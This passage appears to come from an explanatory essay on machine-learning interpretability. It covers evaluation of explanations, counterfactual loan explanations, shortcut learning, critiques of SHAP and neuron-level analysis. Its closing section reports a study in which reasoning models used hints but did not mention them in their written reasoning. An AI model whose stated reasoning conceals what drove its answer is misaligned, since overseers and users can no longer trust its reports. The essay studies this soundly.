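The second challenge is evaluation. Researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, so they can't easily say whether, for example, a decision tree is more interpretable than a network with attention. Du and colleagues add that researchers often don't assess faithfulness at all. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's postcode. The explanation alone doesn't show whether the model uses postcodes, in which case the lender should fix the model, or the explanation is wrong, in which case the lender should fix the explanation method.

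The article refers to three kinds of interpretability evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on the people and the task they are meant for. For example, loan officers might review real applications with and without explanations, while researchers count how many of the model's errors the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the results with those from explanations written by people. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

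*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that ordinary volunteers can do. Researchers might show volunteers an applicant and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's decision, or say what would have to be different to change it. They might also ask which of two explanations is better, but this is a poor test of faithfulness, since people may prefer an explanation that is wrong.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features a model uses, and try to improve it. This avoids the expense of experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after such experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Otherwise, researchers could make decision trees smaller without knowing whether anyone understands them better.

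### Explaining a refused mortgage

Du and colleagues think most explanations suit researchers better than the public. A developer can use a list of scores for every feature, but it will overwhelm someone who only wants to know why a bank refused them a mortgage. They recommend explanations that are contrastive, selective, credible and conversational, drawing largely on Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

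A *contrastive* explanation says why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a refused applicant may ask why a neighbour got a mortgage and they did not. The article's method computes feature attributions for both people and compares them. In the loan model, suppose the neighbour has a high income, an average credit history and the same high debt as the applicant, written (1, 0, 1). The neighbour scores 1 and gets the loan, because the model approves scores of 0 or more.

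| Feature | Applicant | Neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Credit history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score | −3 | +1 | 4 |

The bank treated the applicant and the neighbour differently entirely because of their incomes. Debt counted equally against both, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The applicant may instead ask how to get approved. This calls for a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have to change for the decision to be different. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for the input x′ that minimises

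λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score for the changed applicant, y′ is the score needed and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the loan model, raising income from −1 to 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0, which reverses the refusal. If the average income is £40,000 and the standard deviation is £10,000, the applicant earns £30,000 and would need £45,000. These happen to be the figures that Wachter and colleagues use in their own loan example.

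Raising income alone is the smallest change that would bring the score to 0, but the applicant may be unable to earn more. Du and colleagues therefore recommend offering several alternatives. Here, average income combined with average debt would also bring the score to 0. They suggest finding alternatives with the techniques that produce adversarial inputs, but this risks the artifacts they warn about elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues note that those techniques usually make small changes to many features, and the results may not correspond to anything real.

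A *selective* explanation gives only the main reasons, such as a poor credit history and a low income relative to debt. Similarly, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, but it sets no fixed number. However, Miller describes an experiment that varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations for song recommendations. Participants understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, and they liked accurate but incomplete explanations least.

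The advice to be *credible* is more troubling. Du and colleagues say that a good explanation might agree with what users already know. If the top reasons for a refusal were that the applicant was single and had only finished high school, people would trust the explanation less than one that cited credit history and debt. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the implausible explanation may still be faithful, because the model may be relying on the wrong evidence, but they don't say which should take priority when credibility and faithfulness conflict.

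Suppose a lender's model subtracts two points from the score of anyone who is single:

score = 2 × income + history − debt − 2 × single

An unmarried applicant with an income of 0.5, average history and average debt scores −1, and the lender refuses the loan. A married applicant with the same finances scores 1 and gets it. The lender could truthfully tell the unmarried applicant that an income of 1 would have been enough. This explanation is selective, contrastive and credible, but it hides the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model used race, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

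US credit law has prohibited discrimination by marital status since 1974, according to the Federal Reserve (1999). Under the official guidance on refusal notices, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender also can't tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the factor the lender used. Under these rules, faithfulness comes first. Miller reports that people more readily accept explanations that fit their beliefs, but this is a finding about what persuades people. A program that dropped implausible reasons would also have dropped the asthma rule, which was useful to the doctors because they found it hard to believe.

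The remaining recommendation, that explanations be *conversational*, is a partial remedy. Du and colleagues mainly mean that the content and format should suit the listener, for example by giving a lay user a spoken explanation. But a real conversation also lets the applicant choose the comparison. Someone who suspects discrimination can ask whether a married person with the same finances would have got the loan, and the lender can answer by changing only the marital status and rerunning the original model.

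## How the article's claims fared, 2020 to 2026

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 974 citations of *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Many of the methods it covers are still in use. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, lists LIME and permutation importance among the common ways to explain a model. The post also notes a growing body of research on the limitations of such methods. CACM published some of that criticism.

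### Matching methods to uses

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers design methods to do well on narrow technical measures, then claim that the methods serve broad purposes such as trust and debugging. Few studies had tested whether a method that did well on the measures also helped anyone. The article first appeared in acmqueue, the ACM's magazine for practitioners, and CACM republished it in August 2022.

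Chen and colleagues wanted researchers to treat explanation methods like a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. To find out what an explanation method is good for, they proposed three steps:

1. *Problem definition.* Researchers and users agree on a specific question. A data scientist who wants to debug an image classifier might ask whether it relies on one object to detect another, such as the sea to detect a surfboard.
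2. *Method selection.* They choose methods that might answer it. One candidate here is a feature attribution method, which could show whether the classifier's answer depends on the sea.
3. *Method evaluation.* They test whether the method works for that purpose. For example, researchers could train some classifiers to rely on the sea and others not to, then see whether data scientists can tell them apart.

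By this standard, the three uses in the 2020 article are too broad. "Debugging" covers many problems, and a method that detects when a model relies on backgrounds may be useless for finding mislabelled training data. Chen and colleagues also think the designers of intrinsically interpretable models should say what those models help people find out. But their article mostly describes work that remained to be done. Its diagram of methods and uses has a cloud in the middle because researchers had established so few connections between the two. In December 2023, Alessio Malizia and Fabio Paternò were still asking in CACM why explainable AI was falling short of expectations.

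### Shortcuts in language models

In January 2024, Du, Hu and three new co-authors reviewed research on *shortcut learning* in CACM. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that gives the right answer in its training data but often fails elsewhere. This research is relevant to the 2020 article's claim that explanations help with debugging.

Many of the examples come from a task in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words and contradictions often occur together in the training data, so models often answered "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contained a word such as "never" or "no", which they could do without comparing the sentences. The people who wrote the training examples often produced a sentence that followed from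 the first by just deleting some words, so models also learned to treat overlapping words as a sign that one sentence followed from another.

Some of the evidence comes from integrated gradients, the attribution method that Mudrakarta and colleagues had used on question-answering networks. The method gave high scores to negation words and to function words such as "is" when applied to models based on BERT, a widely used language model. Other researchers traced predictions back to the training examples that had influenced them most, and found that those examples had the same quirks, such as heavy overlap between the two sentences.

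Tests on unfamiliar data support this diagnosis without relying on any explanation method. The accuracy of BERT's basic version fell by more than 20% on data that lacked the quirks of its training set. One such test, HANS, contains pairs like "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

The remedies had limited success. Developers can filter the training data, or give more weight to examples that are hard for the model. They can also use explanations during training, by penalising a model when its attribution scores are high for words that people have marked as irrelevant. This has improved performance on unfamiliar data, but it works only for shortcuts that people already know about. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, the corrected versions of BERT consistently scored below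 70%.

One study used explanation methods to examine models after such a correction. It found more bias in their inner layers than before, which suggests that the improvement came from the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Test scores alone would not have revealed this. Explanations therefore proved more useful for finding shortcuts and checking corrections than for making them. Choosing a better model often helped more. For example, RoBERTa, a model of similar size to BERT but with a different training procedure, beat it on HANS by around 20% with no special correction.

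The review concentrates on models with fewer than a billion weights, which is small by current standards. GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion weights, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data in most tests, but it still did much worse on HANS examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer than on those where it gave the right one.

### Shapley values

In July 2024, CACM published an attack on a method that the 2020 article did not cover. *Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Bank Underground defines SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning, as a method that gives each feature "its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features". For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

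φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. In the usual version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The factorial fraction makes the result an average over every order in which the features could be fixed.

Averaging avoids the zeros that occlusion gave both income and record when an applicant had a high income and a spotless record but the lender required only one of them. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a spotless record, so the lender approves three quarters of them. Fixing the applicant's high income first raises the average approval rate from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. Fixing it after the record adds nothing, because the rate is already 1. Income's average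 contribution is therefore 1/8, and so is the record's.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability Is Not a Game*, argued that such scores can nevertheless mislead people about which features matter. The smallest example comes from a later paper, by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), *The Explanation Game*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and gives these outputs:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
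|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the last row. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second feature is. The first feature therefore settles the matter, and the second seems irrelevant. To calculate the Shapley values, start with the averages:

- With neither feature fixed, the average output is 3/4.
- With only the first fixed at 1, it is 1.
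- With only the second fixed at 1, it is 5/4.
- With both fixed, it is 1.

Fixing the first feature before the second raises the average by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1. Fixing it after the second lowers the average by 1/4, from 5/4 to 1. The changes cancel, so the feature that determines the output scores 0. Fixing the second feature before the first raises the average by 1/2, from 3/4 to 5/4, and fixing it after the first leaves the average at 1. The irrelevant feature therefore scores 1/4, the mean of 1/2 and 0.

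The arithmetic is correct, but whether it refutes Shapley values depends on what people use the scores for. Someone who knew only that the second feature was 1 would be right to raise their estimate of the output from 3/4 to 5/4, and the score reflects this. But someone who asks why this input produced this output usually wants to know what the result depended on, and the score would mislead them. The second feature's score comes entirely from rows where the first feature is 0, and the input being explained is not one of those rows.

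Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier version of the CACM article, estimates how common the problem is. They checked all 65,534 rules that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer, excluding the two that always give the same answer. They called a feature relevant if it belonged to some minimal set of features whose values guaranteed the prediction. In 61.72% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Because each rule has sixteen inputs, the rate per prediction is much lower, about 10%. Most of these rules don't resemble trained models, so neither figure shows how often a bank's SHAP scores would be wrong.

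Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the choice of v rather than Shapley's formula. Their repaired score, *nuSHAP*, keeps the formula but replaces the average output with a quantity based on logic. They point out that measures of voting power, an older use of Shapley values, also avoid such averages, since they are based on whether a group has enough members to win. Similarly, if v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, the first feature in the example correctly scores 1 and the second scores 0.

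Marques-Silva was still promoting the repair in July 2026, in a conference talk called *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists some competing proposals, including scores based on other measures of voting power. The main obstacle for methods based on logic is the amount of computation they need, because proving that a few features guarantee a prediction means ruling out every exception, which is hard for a large model.

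### What single neurons represent

Du, Liu and Hu concluded in 2020 that one neuron may respond to several related things, such as human and animal faces. Around the same time, other researchers were finding neurons that seemed to respond to *unrelated* things. The most famous one, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

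The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the pattern and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, the tests give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network can identify it by ignoring negative results. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so a person studying that neuron alone would find a meaningless mixture.

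In 2023, Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers and others turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which try to recover the separate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns d and describes the first network's activations a as a combination of a few of them, by minimising

|a − Σ cᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

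Here cᵢ is the strength of pattern i. The first term keeps the description accurate, and the second, like the corresponding term in LIME, keeps most strengths at zero. But researchers then study the second network's approximation of the first, which may be unfaithful.

Several groups have since returned to analysing neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions based on a language model's own neurons could be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence, including a much-cited example in which InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later part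 of the network used the information supposedly stored there.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons came to represent broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not start combining unrelated concepts.

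Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things acquired those responses in related steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the 2020 article's example of a neuron that responds to human and animal faces is more typical than its example of one that responds to cats and cars. But Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function.

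*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported firmer measurements from the same company. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a better test than asking whether a description sounds right, since a wrong description would lead to wrong predictions. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

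*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody could follow a prediction through that many, and the network would still fail Lipton's test of simulatability. The reply did not test the 90% estimate.

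Anthropic also returned to the question in November 2026, when *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", which appears in the names John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automatic description based on what activated the neuron didn't mention the name. Activation maximization, the 2020 article's main method for interpreting neurons, has the same limitation because it only searches for inputs that activate a neuron.

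Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show how often a neuron contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. They also tested whether neurons are useful, as Chen and colleagues would have wanted. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

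### Written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which users may see. It reads like an explanation but need not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

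As with occlusion, the evidence comes from changing the input and rerunning the original model, so it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning sounds plausible. The test covers only one kind of omission, and newer models have replaced both models tested. But in most cases where the hint changed the answer, a reader of the written reasoning would not have learned why.
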